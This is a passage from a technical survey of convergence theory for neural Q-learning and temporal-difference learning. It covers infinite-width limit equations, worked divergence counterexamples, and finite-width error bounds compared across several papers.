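The square bracket is the Bellman error at $x'$, the average TD error there. The value at $x$ changes by a weighted sum of the Bellman errors at all the pairs, where each weight is how often the agent visits that pair multiplied by the kernel between that pair and $x$. A task with 20 states and 4 actions gives 80 coupled equations. If the kernel were zero between different pairs, the equations would describe Q-learning with a table.

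The starting values $Q_0$ are random and normally distributed, because the untrained network's output is a scaled sum of many independent units. Given $Q_0$, the equation determines all later values.

The derivation needs several assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, and the rewards are bounded.
- The nonlinearity is bounded and twice continuously differentiable. This admits tanh and the sigmoid but excludes the ReLU.
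- The initial weights are independent across units and have mean zero, with bounded output weights.
- The behaviour policy never changes, and in the long run it visits every pair with positive frequency. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use uniformly random actions in their proofs, though they note that other fixed policies would do.

The fixed behaviour policy is the assumption furthest from practice. $\mu$ is constant in this equation, but an agent that explores on-policy changes $\mu$ as it learns.

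### Following the equation for a finite time

For any fixed training time $T$, the network's values over the first $mT$ updates converge in distribution to the solution of the equation as $m$ grows. This result does not guarantee that the solution is accurate. If the solution grows without bound, the values of a wide enough network will grow with it up to time $T$.

The theorem does not specify how wide the network must be for the approximation to be accurate. The constants in the proof can grow exponentially with the training time $T$. A fixed number of updates also covers less training time in a wider network. A million updates correspond to $T = 1000$ at width 1,000 but only $T = 100$ at width 10,000.

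### The only resting point

At a resting point, the kernel-weighted sum of Bellman errors is zero for every state-action pair. If the matrix $A$ is invertible and every $\mu(x')$ is positive, each Bellman error must then be zero. The values therefore satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal Q-function. The limiting network can represent any assignment of values to the pairs, so no projection appears.

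Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that $A$ is positive definite, and so invertible, under some further conditions. The nonlinearity must not be a polynomial and must grow more slowly than any power. The initial weights must be able to fall in any region of the allowed range, and the input vectors must point in distinct directions. For any coefficients $z_i$, the part of the kernel that comes from training the output weights contributes

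$$\mathbb{E}_w\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i z_i\,\sigma(w^\top x_i)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

to $z^\top A z$, and the part from the input weights can't be negative. Under these conditions the functions $\sigma(w^\top x_i)$ are linearly independent, so unless all the $z_i$ are zero, the sum is nonzero at some $w$. By continuity it is nonzero nearby too, and some of the initial units fall there.

This is an advantage over a finite network, where nonconvexity in the weights could create many resting points. But a resting point can be unstable, so that a small disturbance moves the solution away from it.

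### Why the kernel blocks the usual proof

When the values are stored in a table, the Bellman operator multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the entry with the largest error always moves towards its optimal value.

The classical convergence proofs for Q-learning require each value to respond only to its own Bellman error, so they would need a diagonal matrix in place of $A$. With a neural network, other Bellman errors can increase the largest error faster than its own Bellman error reduces it. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos give this as the reason those proofs don't cover their equation.

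They used a different measure of distance. Let $e(x)$ be the current value minus the optimal one. The measure is $Y = \tfrac12 e^\top A^{-1}e$, chosen so that the kernel cancels when we differentiate it:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = -\eta\sum_x\mu(x)\,e(x)^2 + \eta\gamma\sum_x\mu(x)\,e(x)\,g(x).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the expected difference between the highest current value and the highest optimal value at the next state. The first term shrinks the error, but the second may increase it. Since $eg \le \tfrac12(e^2+g^2)$, the remaining step is to bound $g^2$.

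The square of the error in a maximum over actions is at most the largest squared error among the actions, and so at most their sum. That sum is $K$ times the average over uniformly random actions. Because the agent really does act uniformly at random and $\mu$ is its long-run distribution, averaging over the next pair gives the same result as averaging over the current one. Hence $\sum\mu g^2 \le K\sum\mu e^2$, and

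$$\frac{dY}{dt} \le -\eta\Bigl(1 - \frac{\gamma(1+K)}{2}\Bigr)\sum_x\mu(x)\,e(x)^2 .$$

The bracket is positive when

$$\gamma < \frac{2}{1+K},$$

and the error then falls exponentially. The guaranteed rate is slower if the agent rarely visits some pair or if the kernel has a small eigenvalue.

With one action, the bound allows every $\gamma$ below 1, which gives the familiar result for on-policy TD. With two actions $\gamma$ must be below 0.67, with four below 0.4, and with 18 below about 0.11. At $\gamma = 0.4$, a reward five steps away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one, so the guarantee covers only very short-sighted agents. Part of the restriction comes from the proof, which loosely bounds a maximum by a sum (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would already improve the bound to $1/\sqrt K$). An example below shows that the rest of the restriction is genuine.

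### Every discount factor for a finite horizon

The difficulty disappears if the task ends after a fixed number of steps $J$. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos give the network separate output weights for each time step $j$ and shared input weights for all steps. The target for the value at step $j$ depends only on the values at step $j+1$, and the final reward is known.

In the infinite-width limit, errors at one step don't disturb another through the shared input weights. The kernel terms that connect two different steps $j$ and $l$ contain the average of $c_i^{(j)}c_i^{(l)}$ over the hidden units, where $c_i^{(j)}$ is unit $i$'s output weight for step $j$. This average tends to zero because the output weights for different steps start out independent with mean zero.

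At the last decision step the target is fixed, so learning is ordinary regression with a positive definite kernel, and it converges. Once those values have settled, the targets at the previous step are nearly fixed, so its values converge too. The same argument then applies to each earlier step, back to the first. The proof works for every $\gamma$ up to and including 1, with any number of actions.

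The tradeoff is a stronger assumption about the data. Every state-action pair must have positive probability at every time step, including the first, which rules out any task that always starts in the same state. Long horizons also require many sets of output weights. To approximate an endless task with $\gamma = 0.99$ so that the neglected rewards make up at most 1% of the largest possible total, the network would need about 460 sets.

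### Two states that diverge at infinite width

Take again the two zero-reward states that earlier had values $w$ and $2w$, where state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 back to itself. We evaluate them by TD, so there is no maximum in the target. The values are now $V_1$ and $V_2$, and the kernel is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1.9\\ 1.9 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $4 - 3.61 = 0.39$, so it is positive definite. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, and let 90% of the updates come from state 1 and 10% from state 2. The Bellman errors are $0.9V_2 - V_1$ at state 1 and $-0.1V_2$ at state 2. With $\eta = 1$ the limit equation becomes

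$$\frac{dV_1}{dt} = 0.9(0.9V_2 - V_1) + 0.19(-0.1V_2) = -0.9\,V_1 + 0.791\,V_2,$$

$$\frac{dV_2}{dt} = 1.71(0.9V_2 - V_1) + 0.4(-0.1V_2) = -1.71\,V_1 + 1.499\,V_2 .$$

The matrix of this system has trace $0.599$ and determinant $0.00351$, so its eigenvalues are about 0.593 and 0.006. Both are positive, so any nonzero error grows. A typical error eventually doubles every 1.2 units of time, or about 12,000 updates in a network of width 10,000. The optimum is still the only resting point, but it is unstable.

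The usual proof fails, for example, when $V_1 = 10$ and $V_2 = 20$. The error is largest at state 2, and that state's Bellman error lowers it at a rate of 0.8. But the Bellman error of 8 at state 1 raises it through the kernel at a rate of 13.7.

The general test for a fixed kernel is to check the signs of the eigenvalues. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) proves an equivalent criterion for Q-learning on a fixed dataset. Once the kernel and the highest-valued actions stop changing, the TD errors diverge if and only if such a matrix has an eigenvalue with positive real part.

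The kernel in the example is quite ordinary. For ReLU units without bias terms, doubling the length of an input doubles its kernel with every other input and quadruples its kernel with itself. For unit-length inputs, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, give a formula that for one hidden layer reduces to

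$$\kappa(\theta) = \Bigl(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\Bigr)\cos\theta + \frac{\sin\theta}{2\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs and the kernel of an input with itself is 1. At an angle of about 11 degrees, $\kappa$ is 0.95. If one of the two inputs is also twice as long as the other, the result is the matrix above. This could easily happen to an agent that feeds a raw distance or speed into its network.

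If both inputs have length 1 and the angle stays the same, the kernel's diagonal entries are 1 and its off-diagonal entries are 0.95. The trace is about $-0.14$ and the determinant is still positive, so the errors shrink. With two states and equal-length inputs, TD converges for any sampling weights and any $\gamma < 1$, because no kernel entry exceeds the diagonal entries, which keeps the trace negative.

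Normalising the inputs to equal length removes one cause of divergence, but it does not guarantee convergence when there are more states. One counterexample has eleven states arranged like Baird's star, with ten outer states that lead to an eleventh, which leads to itself. The kernel is 1 on the diagonal, 0.5 between any two outer states, and 0.7 between each outer state and the eleventh, and it is also positive definite. The discount $\gamma$ is still 0.9, and 90% of the updates come from the outer states in equal shares. If the outer values start equal, they stay equal, and the equation reduces to a two-variable system whose matrix has trace $0.062$ and a positive determinant, so the errors grow again.

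*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) measures such kernels for randomly initialised networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 256 units, using data from a simulated walking robot. The diagonal entries tended to grow with width. ReLU networks commonly had the largest diagonal entries and also the largest off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal, so updating one of their values tends to change the others strongly. This doesn't prove that ReLU agents diverge, because divergence also depends on the transitions and the data.

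### An example inside the theorem's assumptions

The two-state example falls outside the setting of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos because its sampling weights differ from how often an agent following the transitions would visit each state. Q-learning can produce the same kind of mismatch within their setting, because the target uses the highest-valued action while the agent acts at random.

Take a single state with two actions, both of which lead back to it with zero reward. The agent picks them equally often, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the kernel between the two actions is the same matrix $A$ as before. As long as the second action has the higher value and $\eta = 1$, the equation is

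$$\frac{dQ_1}{dt} = \tfrac12(-Q_1 + 0.855\,Q_2), \qquad \frac{dQ_2}{dt} = \tfrac12(-1.9\,Q_1 + 1.605\,Q_2).$$

Starting from $Q_1 = 0.544$ and $Q_2 = 1$, both values grow at a rate of about 0.285 and keep the same ratio, so the second action always has the higher value and the growth never ends. Nearby starting points lead to the same growth. The network's initial values are random, so they fall in this region with positive probability.

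A smooth, bounded nonlinearity can produce this kernel. If the initial input weights of a tanh network are small, its units are nearly linear and the kernel is nearly proportional to the dot product of the inputs. Inputs of lengths 1 and 2, about 18 degrees apart, then give $A$ up to a constant factor. All the assumptions hold, yet the equation can diverge at $\gamma = 0.95$. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos hoped that later work would extend their convergence result to every $\gamma$ below 1. This example shows that such an extension needs an additional condition on the kernel, the data or the algorithm.

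### Differential equations in place of the Bellman equation

Cohen, Jiang and Sirignano (2023) applied the same idea to partial differential equations in *Neural Q-learning for solving PDEs*. Their network has to satisfy $\mathcal{L}Q = 0$ inside a region, where $\mathcal{L}$ combines a function with its derivatives, and take given values on the boundary. Minimising the squared residual $(\mathcal{L}Q)^2$ by gradient descent requires the derivative of $\mathcal{L}Q$ with respect to the weights. Their method uses the derivative of $-Q$ instead, much as Q-learning ignores how its target depends on the weights.

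As the network widens, training follows $dQ/dt = \alpha\,\mathcal{B}\mathcal{L}Q$, where $\mathcal{B}$ averages the residual over the region with the kernel as weight. Any fixed point solves the differential equation. For convergence to the solution, Cohen and colleagues required $\mathcal{L}$ to be strongly monotone, meaning that for some constant $\lambda > 0$ and any two functions $f$ and $g$ with zero boundary values,

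$$\langle f-g,\ \mathcal{L}f-\mathcal{L}g\rangle \le -\lambda\,\lVert f-g\rVert^2 .$$

This inequality corresponds to the property that makes linear TD converge on-policy. If $\mathcal{L}Q$ is the Bellman error of a fixed policy and the averages use that policy's stationary distribution, the inequality holds with $\lambda = 1-\gamma$. It fails in the two-state example, because the left-hand side is positive for values of 1 and 2 compared with zero, at $0.9(1)(0.8) + 0.1(2)(-0.2) = 0.68$.

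When the inputs form a continuous region instead of a finite set, the kernel has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero, so the exponential rate from the finite case is no longer guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues still proved convergence in mean square along almost every sequence of times. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) applies the approach to the differential equations of continuous-time control and proves that the finite network's kernel approaches its limit throughout any fixed training period.

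### Scalings between $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/m$

Actor-critic methods train an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate the Q-function of the actor's current policy. Lam, Sirignano and Wang (2024), in *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, derived a limit equation for these methods at output scale $1/\sqrt m$, with data from the actor's changing policy plus some random exploration. In the limit, the critic converges to the value function of the current policy if exploration fades slowly enough.

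Georgoudios, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms*, studied how the result depends on the output scale. They scaled the output by $1/m^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, and used a critic step size of $\alpha/m^{2-2\beta}$. For each such $\beta$, the weight distribution stays at its initial value in the limit, so the features are still fixed. The limit equation also does not depend on $\beta$, which affects only how a finite network deviates from it.

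Georgoudios and colleagues expanded this deviation in powers of $m$. Its largest non-random part, a bias, is of order $m^{\beta-1}$, and the random part left over from initialisation is of order $m^{1/2-\beta}$. Leaving out constants, a network of width 10,000 has deviations of about these sizes:

| $\beta$ | Non-random part | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.016 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
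| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.016 |

The larger of the two is smallest at $\beta = 3/4$, while the variance between training runs keeps falling as $\beta$ approaches 1.

Georgoudios and colleagues trained networks of width 10,000 on a small forest-management problem with $\gamma = 0.7$, a hundred times for each scale. The policy and its reward varied less with larger $\beta$, as predicted, and scales near $\beta = 1$ gave both the least variation and the fastest convergence. They suggest that the non-random errors shrink quickly during training, so the random ones matter more in the end.

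One small task is weak evidence for a general rule. The expansion is also least informative near $\beta = 1$, where the experimental results looked best, because the correction $m^{\beta-1}$, which is meant to be small, is close to 1 there even at width 10,000. The features of such a network may change noticeably during training, and if they do, an equation with a fixed kernel no longer describes it well.

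## How wide is wide enough when features stay fixed

Finite-width proofs give a width at which a real network comes close to the limit described by the infinite-width equation, which the equation alone does not provide. They bound the error of a network with $m$ hidden units after $T$ updates, so a reader can put in numbers for $m$ and $T$.

### Keeping the weights in a ball

Cai and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind, for TD with one hidden layer of ReLU units, output scale $1/\sqrt m$ and inputs of length 1. The output weights are fixed at random to $+1$ or $-1$, so training changes only the input weights $W$. Each update uses an independent transition from the stationary distribution of the evaluated policy, though an appendix extends the proof to correlated data.

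The algorithm differs from ordinary TD in two ways. If an update takes $W$ further than a distance $B$ from its starting point $W(0)$, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point within that distance. The final estimate also uses the average of the weights over all updates instead of the last weights.

This projection keeps the weights bounded but doesn't make the values accurate. In the two-state example with off-policy data, the weight would grow until it reached the edge of the ball and stay there. Accuracy has to come from the on-policy data. Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*, point out that practitioners don't use this projection.

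### The proof in three moves

The proof first compares the network with its linearised version, in which each unit stays on or off for a given input as it was at the start:

$$\hat Q(x;W) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i\,\mathbf 1\{w_i(0)^\top x > 0\}\,w_i^\top x .$$

Here $b_i$ is the fixed output weight. The two versions differ only at units that have switched on or off. A unit can switch at $x$ only if $|w_i(0)^\top x|$ was smaller than the distance $w_i$ has since moved. That distance is typically at most $B/\sqrt m$, so up to a constant, a fraction $B/\sqrt m$ of the units switch, or 1% for $B=1$ and $m=10{,}000$. The squared difference in output is at most $4B^2$ times this fraction, so it is of order $B^3m^{-1/2}$.

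This step assumes that the inputs are well spread out. For every unit vector $w$, the probability that $|w^\top x|\le\tau$ must be at most a constant times $\tau$. The assumption fails if any input has positive probability, because we can choose $w$ perpendicular to that input and set $\tau=0$. As stated, the theorem therefore excludes tasks with finitely many states.

The second part of the argument uses the contraction from linear TD. The linearised network is a linear model trained on-policy, so its projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution, $\hat Q(x;W^*)$. With step size $(1-\gamma)/8$, an average update reduces $\lVert W-W^*\rVert^2$ by at least $(1-\gamma)^2/8$ times the current mean-square error. The squared distance starts at no more than $B^2$ and can't fall below zero, so the mean-square errors over all $T$ updates add up to at most $8B^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, and their average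 shrinks as $1/T$. Updates from single transitions are noisy and require a smaller step size, so the average error shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt T$.

Finally, the proof adds the linearisation error. The real update differs from the linearised one by a vector of length about $B^{3/2}m^{-1/4}$, the square root of the squared difference above. At worst this vector points directly away from $W^*$, and its effect on the squared distance is its length times a distance of order $B$. The complete bound is

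$$\mathbb E\bigl[(Q_{\text{out}}(x)-\hat Q(x;W^*))^2\bigr] \le \frac{16(B^2+\sigma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T} + O\bigl(B^3m^{-1/2}+B^{5/2}m^{-1/4}\bigr),$$

where $Q_{\text{out}}$ is the network with averaged weights and $\sigma^2$, of order $B^2$, bounds the variance of a single update.

Even for an infinitely wide network, this bound is weak at high discount factors. Moving the weights by $B$ changes the output by at most $B$, so the projection alone keeps the squared error below $4B^2$. The first term falls below $4B^2$ only when $T$ exceeds $16/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 160,000 updates at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1.6 billion at $\gamma=0.99$.

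### Deeper networks and correlated data

Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, extended the method to Q-learning with ReLU networks of any depth. Their data come from a single run of a fixed behaviour policy, and the distribution of states must approach its long-run limit at a geometric rate from any starting state. Correlation between successive transitions then increases the error only by a factor for the mixing time (how long the distribution takes to get close to that limit) and some logarithmic factors, and the error still falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$.

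The width error is worse, at order $m^{-1/6}$. Xu and Gu bound the change in a deep ReLU network's gradient by a quantity that grows with the cube root of the ball's radius. In their scaling the radius is of order $m^{-1/2}$, so its cube root is of order $m^{-1/6}$.

This theorem adds a condition on the behaviour policy, as does a Q-learning version by Cai and colleagues, which has the same rates as their TD result.

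### From rates to widths

Ignoring constants, an error term of 0.1 requires about $10^4$ units at the rate $m^{-1/4}$ and $10^6$ at $m^{-1/6}$. An error term of 0.01 requires $10^8$ and $10^{12}$ units, respectively. These are mean-square errors, so 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in the values themselves. Halving the mean-square error multiplies the required width by 16 at the first rate and by 64 at the second. In a network with several hidden layers of width $10^6$, each weight matrix between hidden layers has $10^{12}$ entries.

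The ignored factors can matter more than the rate. The term $B^{5/2}m^{-1/4}$ stays constant only if $m$ grows as $B^{10}$, so doubling the radius $B$ requires about a thousand times the width. The $O$-notation also hides a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which arises because the contraction that counteracts the linearisation error weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is 100, and offsetting it takes $100^4$ (a hundred million) times the width.

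All of these are upper bounds. A much narrower network may learn just as well, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

### What the ball can reach

So far the bound measures the distance to $\hat Q(x;W^*)$, the solution of the projected equation, and not to the true Q-function. For TD, Cai and colleagues show that the distance from $\hat Q(x;W^*)$ to the true Q-function $Q^\pi$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the approximation error $\lVert \Pi Q^\pi - Q^\pi\rVert_\mu$, as with linear features. Here $\Pi$ projects onto the functions that the linearised network can represent with weights inside the ball, so this error is zero only if $Q^\pi$ is one of those functions.

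Extra width does not remove the limit on which functions the network can reach. As the width $m$ grows, the reachable functions approach the set of all $f_0+h$, where $f_0$ is the network's random initial output and $h$ has norm at most $B$. This norm, from the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of the tangent kernel, measures how far the weights must move in total to produce $h$. A wider network spreads the same total movement over more units.

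For inputs of length 1, this kernel has $K(x,x)=\tfrac12$, so no value can move more than $B/\sqrt2$ from its starting point. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma=0.99$. The true value is then 100 everywhere, so $B$ must be at least about 141. Based on the term $B^{5/2}m^{-1/4}$, a typical error of 10 requires about $3\times10^{13}$ units, ignoring constants. If we divide all rewards by 100, the same relative accuracy requires about $3\times10^9$ units.

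Sharp changes also require a larger norm. The values of $h$ at two inputs 6 degrees apart can differ by at most about $0.2B$. If the true values at two such inputs differ by 10, $B$ must be around 50 or more, unless the initial output already accounts for part of the difference.

The random function $f_0$ adds its own error. Cayci and colleagues remove it by initializing units in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, so that the network's initial output is exactly zero.

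### A gap in the Q-learning bound

Xu and Gu give a similar bound on the distance from the projected solution to the optimal Q-function $Q^*$, also with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proof requires the projected max operator to be a contraction with factor $\gamma$. But with a maximum in the target, the Bellman operator is only guaranteed to shrink the largest gap between two functions by $\gamma$, while the projection is only guaranteed not to increase their mean-square gap. Their condition on the behaviour policy is supposed to make the combined operator a contraction despite this mismatch.

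Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the gradient of the network at initialisation. The condition requires some $\alpha>1$ such that, for every weight vector $\theta$,

$$\alpha\gamma^2\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_b\bigl(\theta^\top\phi(s,b)\bigr)^2\Bigr] < \mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(\theta^\top\phi(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $a$ is the action the behaviour policy takes. The difference between two linearised networks has the form $\theta^\top\phi$, so the max operator brings them closer by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt\alpha$. This is enough to prove convergence to the projected solution. But $Q^*$ is not a linearised network unless the approximation error is zero, so the condition doesn't cover the distance between the projected solution and $Q^*$.

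A small example with a linear model shows that the step can fail. The example has one state and two actions that both return to it, with rewards 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, so $Q^*$ is 9 for the first action and 10 for the second. The behaviour policy picks the second action once in a thousand steps. The model's only weight $w$ is its value for the first action, and its value for the second is always 0.

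The condition holds with $\alpha=1.2$, since $1.2\times0.81=0.972$ is less than 0.999. The best fit to $Q^*$ is $w=9$, with a mean-square error of 0.1. Xu and Gu's final theorem, which includes an extra factor of 3, would then limit the mean-square error of the projected solution to $3\times0.1/(1-\gamma)^2=30$. But the only solution of the projected equation, $w=0.9\max(w,0)$, is $w=0$, where the mean-square error is 81.

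The proof can be repaired by first comparing the projected solution with $\Pi Q^*$, which is a linearised network. This gives

$$\lVert \hat Q-Q^*\rVert_\mu \le \lVert\Pi Q^*-Q^*\rVert_\mu + \frac{\gamma}{1-1/\sqrt\alpha}\,\bigl\lVert \max_b|\Pi Q^*-Q^*|\bigr\rVert_\mu ,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the projected solution. The best fit must now be accurate for every action, including those the agent rarely takes. The rates in $T$ and $m$ don't change.

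### Capping each unit, or stopping early

Cayci and colleagues reduced the width required for TD by changing the projection. They limit each unit's movement to $R/\sqrt m$ instead of limiting the total movement to $B$. The total is still at most $R$, but a few units can no longer account for most of it.

The proof by Cai and colleagues allows for the case where the small fraction of units that switch account for all the weight movement, which gives an output error of order $m^{-1/4}$. Capping each unit's movement limits the switched units to a share proportional to their number and reduces the error to order $m^{-1/2}$. The mean-square error is then of order $1/m$, up to logarithmic factors.

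They also analysed TD without projection. They showed that if the step size is small enough, then with high probability no unit moves too far before a chosen stopping time. The guarantee does not cover training past that time. This approach needs more updates because the steps are smaller, and a wider network because the units are less tightly controlled.

Both results assume that the data are independent and that the true value function lies in the kernel's function space, with a known bound on its norm. The assumption about the value function removes the approximation term from the bound.

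### Smooth units and faster rates

*On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky, 2023) replaces ReLU units with smooth ones, such as tanh. With smooth units, which don't switch on and off, the network's gradient changes by only about $m^{-1/2}$ within a ball of fixed radius. The paper's bound on the mean-square error has a width term of the same order. The bound holds for networks of any depth and for correlated data, but only for policy evaluation with finitely many states.

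Tian and colleagues criticise Xu and Gu for using a radius that shrinks as $m^{-1/2}$, which they argue keeps the network too close to its starting point. The radius shrinks partly because of how Xu and Gu scale the network. Their weights start at size $1/\sqrt m$ and their output is multiplied by $\sqrt m$, so the shrinking ball still allows changes of order one in the output, as a fixed ball does in the scaling of Cai and colleagues.

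More usefully, Tian and colleagues compare the trained network with the best actual network in the ball, not the best linearised one. If that network's largest error at any state is 0.01, their bound on the mean-square error contains a term of order 0.01, which allows a typical error of about 0.1. This bound is weaker than the one in the linear theory, where the typical error is at most a fixed multiple of the best possible one.

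They expect the result to be most useful at moderate widths, around 100 units, where a network is linear enough to converge but can still fit more than random features can. In their tests on three small control tasks, networks of about this width gave good approximations, and a fixed radius clearly outperformed a shrinking one.

Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024), in *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, kept the $m^{-1/2}$ width term and improved the rate in $T$ from $1/\sqrt T$ to $1/T$, up to logarithms. Many changes to a wide network's weights do not affect its linearised values at the states in the data. Ke and colleagues ignored those directions in weight space and tracked the distance to a solution only along the rest, where it shrinks faster. Their bound also applies to the final weights, so averaging is unnecessary.

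The faster rate depends on a constant $\lambda_0$, the smallest nonzero singular value of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data, which must stay above zero as the network widens. Ke and colleagues justify this condition for finite tasks, where the tangent kernel is positive definite. In their experiments on discretised control tasks, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value levelled off as width increased, which supports the condition.

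But $\lambda_0$ can be very small. With $n$ state-action pairs and gradients of length about 1, the $n$ nonzero singular values sum to about 1, so the smallest is at most about $1/n$. The width term is proportional to $m^{-1/2}/\lambda_0$. With 1,000 pairs, reducing the error to 0.1 therefore requires at least $10^8$ units, while a table would need only 1,000 entries. Cayci and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier proofs that rely on a positive definite kernel.

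### Agents that cannot see the full state

*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) extends finite-width theory to partially observable tasks (POMDPs), in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. The agent treats its last $\ell$ actions and observations as the state. Huang and colleagues assume filter stability, meaning that the influence of anything older fades geometrically, so the error from ignoring it shrinks exponentially with $\ell$.

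The agent evaluates one policy at a time by TD, using data from that policy, and then improves it. The data change only between evaluation phases. At each step the task restarts with probability $1-\gamma$, so the data mix quickly.

In the simplest version of the bound, the mean-square error due to finite width $m$ is of order $m^{-1/6}+m^{-4/p}$, where $p$ is the number of inputs to the network. The second term comes from a general approximation theorem and dominates when $p$ exceeds 24. This version also assumes that a network achieving that accuracy lies within a fixed distance of the random starting weights.

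Huang and colleagues also show that the regret, the total value lost compared with the best policy, is at most of order $N^{5/6}$ after $N$ steps. This bound requires a width of at least $N^2$ or $N^{p/12}$, whichever is larger. For a million steps, the network would need at least $10^{12}$ units.

### The demands side by side

In the table, $\epsilon$ is the target mean-square error, excluding any approximation error, and the entries leave out constants and logarithms. Cayci and colleagues state their results for the root-mean-square error, so their exponents here are half the published ones.

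| Result | Width | Width at $\epsilon=0.01$ | Updates | Main remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, TD | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $10^8$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | ball projection; spread-out inputs |
| Xu and Gu, Q-learning | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | $10^{12}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | ball projection; condition on a fixed behaviour policy |
| Cayci and colleagues, TD with early stopping | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $10^6$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | independent data; known bound on the norm of the value function |
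| Cayci and colleagues, TD with a cap on each unit | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | $10^2$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | the same, with a cap larger than that bound |
| Tian and colleagues, TD | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $10^4$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | ball projection; smooth units; finitely many states |
| Ke and colleagues, TD | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $10^4$ | $\epsilon^{-1}$ | ball projection; smooth units; $\lambda_0$ bounded above zero |
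| Huang and colleagues, TD in POMDPs | $\epsilon^{-\max(6,\,p/4)}$ | $10^{12}$ or more | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | ball projection; filter stability; restarts; a good network near the start |

The cap on each unit seems to bring the width down to 100, but the explicit formula from Cayci and colleagues, which includes the constants, gives a much larger width. With four inputs, $\gamma=0.9$, a norm bound of 1, a cap $R$ just above 1, and a 10% chance of unlucky initial weights, the formula requires about 1.3 billion units for the table's target of 0.01. Even at that width, the theorem only guarantees a typical error of 0.3 after long training. A norm bound of 1 means that the true values are no larger than 0.5, so estimating zero everywhere would give an error of at most 0.5 without any training.

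## Guarantees when the features can change

An agent that takes images or raw sensor readings as input has to learn which patterns in them matter. The finite-width guarantees don't cover this learning because they rely on the network staying close to a linear model with random features.

Fixed features make learning slow when the value depends on a single direction in a large input. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 20 dimensions, and the true value is a degree-4 pattern (a spherical harmonic) along one unknown direction. Because the units are oriented at random, with no direction more likely than another, the tangent kernel has the same eigenvalue for all 8,645 independent patterns of that degree. The eigenvalues sum to $K(x,x)$, so this eigenvalue is at most $K(x,x)/8645$, and the network learns the pattern very slowly. If the units could turn towards the relevant direction,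 learning could be much faster.

### A scale between the two regimes

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound for TD that allows some of this movement. Their network is

$$Q(x) = \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma(x;\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ holds all the weights of unit $i$, including its output weight. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the mean-field scaling (output scale $1/m$), and $\alpha=\sqrt m$ gives the kernel scaling. The theorem holds $\alpha$ fixed while $m$ grows. Each unit's output must be bounded and smooth in its weights, which excludes the ReLU. The initial weights are standard Gaussian, and the output starts at zero in the infinite-width limit.

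In that limit the network is $Q(x;\rho)=\alpha\int\sigma(x;\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)$, and on-policy TD moves the weight distribution $\rho_t$ according to the transport equation

$$\partial_t\rho_t = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta\cdot\bigl(\rho_t\,g(\theta;\rho_t)\bigr),\qquad g(\theta;\rho)=\alpha\,\mathbb E\bigl[\delta_\rho\,\nabla_\theta\sigma(x;\theta)\bigr],$$

where $\delta_\rho = r+\gamma Q(x';\rho)-Q(x;\rho)$ is the TD error. A unit with weights $\theta$ moves at velocity $\eta g$. With $\eta=1/\alpha^2$, each unit moves by about $1/\alpha$, and the factor $\alpha$ in front of the network turns this into a change of order one in the output.

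### Why the distance to a solution shrinks

Zhang and colleagues track the distance to a solution, as in the proof for linear TD, because there is no loss to descend. They measure it with the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, the root-mean-square distance that units must move to turn one distribution into another under the best pairing.

Let $Q^*$ be the solution of the projected Bellman equation among infinitely wide networks with $\alpha=1$, and let $\bar\rho$ be a weight distribution that produces it. With a larger $\alpha$, the mixture

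$$\rho^* = \Bigl(1-\frac1\alpha\Bigr)\rho_0+\frac1\alpha\,\bar\rho$$

produces the same values, because $\rho_0$ contributes nothing to the output and the factor $\alpha$ cancels the $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=100$ this solution keeps 99% of the initial distribution. Its distance from $\rho_0$ is of order $D/\alpha$, where

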